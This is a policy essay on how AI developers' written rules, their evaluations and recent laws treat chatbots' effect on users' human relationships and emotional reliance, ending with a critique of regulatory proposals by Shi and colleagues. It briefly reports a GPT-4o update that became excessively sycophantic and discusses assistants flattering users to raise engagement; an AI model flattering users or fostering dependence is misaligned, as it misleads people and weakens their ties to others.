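OpenAI makes an unusually specific written commitment in its *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave. A section called "Respect real-world ties" bars the assistant from any kind of relationship that undermines a user's capacity or desire for meaningful relationships with people. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, quoted in *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*, said the section was meant to avoid patterns that could encourage isolation or emotional reliance.

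This is a root-level rule, so neither users nor the companies that build products on OpenAI's models can switch it off. OpenAI chose this level even though it prefers to let users easily override as many instructions as possible, partly to avoid being paternalistic.

The sample replies don't routinely remind users to turn to other people. When a user feels like cutting off all her friends because they never understand her, the approved reply suggests telling them how she feels or talking to someone else she trusts. When a user feels a little lonely tonight, the approved reply offers to chat and mentions nobody else. This is close to the second policy. Another section forbids the assistant to steer users to serve its own agenda, which should limit how hard it presses someone who prefers AI to talk to other people.

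The rule may be stricter than OpenAI intended because it includes the word "desire". In the 28-day trial that OpenAI helped run, people who discussed personal matters with ChatGPT became less likely to choose a human for such conversations. If that counts as less desire for human interaction, an assistant could break the rule over a month without giving any bad replies, and nobody could detect this by reading one conversation.

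OpenAI reorganised the Spec in October 2026 around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists human agency among them, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Another is care, which includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) compared the new version with the old and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so the commitment to real-world ties probably remains in substance.

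For teenagers, OpenAI comes closer to the third policy. Its *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* describes four commitments for users under 18. One is to encourage offline relationships and trusted resources. Another is to put teenagers' safety first even when it conflicts with other goals, so Leo has less right to be left alone than Priya does.

Anthropic leaves more to the model's judgement. According to Askell and colleagues, if someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other beneficial sources of support. They don't specify how often Claude should mention these other sources, or require them to be friends or family.

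They also give an unusual argument against routine reminders. If Anthropic trained Claude to always recommend professional help on emotional topics, even when this didn't help, Claude might learn that it cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. That could affect how it behaves elsewhere. This is a hypothesis about training, but if an assistant ended every reply with a helpline, Ruth might well also conclude that it cared more about covering itself than about her.

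In late 2025, Character.AI stopped allowing users under 18 to have open-ended chats with its characters. This limits who can use the product but does not direct adult users towards other people.

### How far behaviour matches the commitments

A written rule does not guarantee that a model will follow it. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow their developers' published rules, gives the example of an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, although OpenAI's Model Spec prohibited sycophancy.

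OpenAI tested how its models handle emotional reliance in more than 1,000 conversations chosen for their difficulty, using automated scoring to check whether replies followed its policy. It reported that an updated GPT-5 complied 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the version released two months earlier. In a separate test, clinicians found 42% fewer undesired replies from the new model than from GPT-4o. OpenAI also estimated that replies breaking the policy had become about 80% less common in real use.

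These are large improvements if the scoring is right, but the clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time across the mental health topics they reviewed. Experts evidently don't have a settled view of what makes a good reply. The tests also measured whether replies followed OpenAI's policy, not whether users then called a friend.

The company's example of a good reply shows why that matters. A user says she likes talking to AIs more than to real people. ChatGPT answers that it is there to add to the good things people give her, and that she deserves connection with others too. It also says it can be there "anytime", then asks why talking to it feels easier. Her answer might usefully reveal that she fears being judged, but the reply doesn't ask about anyone in her life.

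Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users* reports evaluations of sycophancy and of how Claude handles suicide and self-harm. Reducing sycophancy may well help people's relationships, but these evaluations don't show how often Claude encourages people to turn to a friend, so outsiders can't use them to tell whether Claude follows that part of the constitution.

Outside testers have been more critical of products for teenagers. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media tested the product extensively and found that it failed in five key areas. That was in October 2026, well after OpenAI began publishing its commitments on distress and reliance.

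### What the law requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 243 in October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It covers companion chatbots, defined as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. *Calif. Passes New Laws On Children's Use Of Social Media, AI* (Varona, 2025) notes that they must also remind minors to take breaks. CTV News' *California enacts first US law requiring AI chatbot safety measures* adds that people can sue if an operator's failure to provide safeguards leads to tragedy.

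The law therefore deals with disclosure, crises and minors. The break reminders come closest to protecting human relationships, but Leo can take a break from ChatGPT without talking to anyone else. Some campaigners wanted much more. In The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of AI*, James Steyer of Common Sense Media calls the law "basically a Nothing Burger" and says industry pressure watered it down.

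In September 2026, Newsom signed 13 more bills to protect children online. They include limits on teenagers' interactions with chatbots, according to MLex's *Calif. restricts chatbots, bans teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026), but these limits don't cover Joan or Priya.

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025 and protects users of all ages. Operators must look for signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. They must also tell users at the start of a conversation, and at least every three hours in a long one, that they aren't talking to a human. Like SB 243, the law deals with disclosure and crises but doesn't require chatbots to support users' friendships.

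In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and interact with users emotionally. The draft would have barred providers from designing these services with the goal of replacing social interaction or encouraging dependence. It would also have required providers to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use, and to get a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to minors. The final rules may differ from the draft, and a ban on design goals is hard to enforce because an assistant can replace conversations with friends even if nobody intended it to.

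### The proposals by Shi and colleagues

Shi and colleagues argue that SB 243 and similar laws focus too much on companion apps and on what happens within a single conversation. They propose extending regulation to ordinary assistants and to changes that build up over months.

They want the law to say explicitly that it covers general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. This is well supported, since most people who use AI for support use these products. SB 243 may already cover them, because ChatGPT can clearly meet some social needs. But the law exempts chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance, so its coverage of general-purpose assistants is open to dispute. A wider law would need to limit its duties to personal conversations, so that people don't get warnings about companionship while fixing a spreadsheet.

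The proposal to notify users when a conversation turns from a task to emotional support is weaker. Shi and colleagues argue that most people may not notice the change. That may be true of someone who starts by asking for help with an email and ends up complaining about a colleague, but Ruth knows she is upset. A notice could make her feel she has done something wrong just as she starts to open up, and it wouldn't help her reach Dan. Companies could easily test this by showing the notice in a random half of such conversations.

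Shi and colleagues also want companies to warn people when they sign up that using AI may reduce their preference for human connection. Such a warning would do little harm, but few people would read it, and those who did would reasonably want to know how large the effect was. The best estimate so far comes from a single month-long trial of one model, which OpenAI has since replaced.

Their proposed prompts would periodically encourage users to share the same concerns with a friend, a relative or a mental health professional. If the law fixed how often these prompts appeared, it would impose the third policy on everyone, including Joan. A better rule would require companies to show that their assistants respond well when someone seems isolated, but let the companies choose the wording and timing. This rule would be harder to enforce than one that required a fixed sentence, because regulators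 would have to agree on what responding well means, and OpenAI's clinicians often disagreed about that.

A cap on how much an assistant remembers between emotional conversations might not prevent attachment, because people in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial came to feel more understood by an AI that remembered nothing from one conversation to the next. A cap would also make it harder for an assistant to notice that someone has come back every night for a month, which is the kind of gradual change that Shi and colleagues want regulators to address. A company could detect this pattern by counting emotional conversations without storing what the user said, but the assistant would still forget details such as Joan's choir.

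The most promising proposal may be to stop companies from using emotional conversations to increase engagement. Shi and colleagues argue that rewarding time spent, messages sent and return visits pushes companies to build assistants that flatter users. The rule would place the burden on the company, so Ruth wouldn't have to read a notice or explain why she hadn't rung anyone. It would be difficult to enforce, because a company that trains an assistant on users' ratings may reward flattery without measuring how long anyone stays.

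Shi and colleagues would also require major AI companies to publish independent audits of whether heavy use of AI for emotional support correlates with loneliness or less human contact. As in the surveys, a correlation wouldn't show which came first. But companies hold usage records that outside researchers rarely see, and even simple figures on how often people come back for support over a year would be new.
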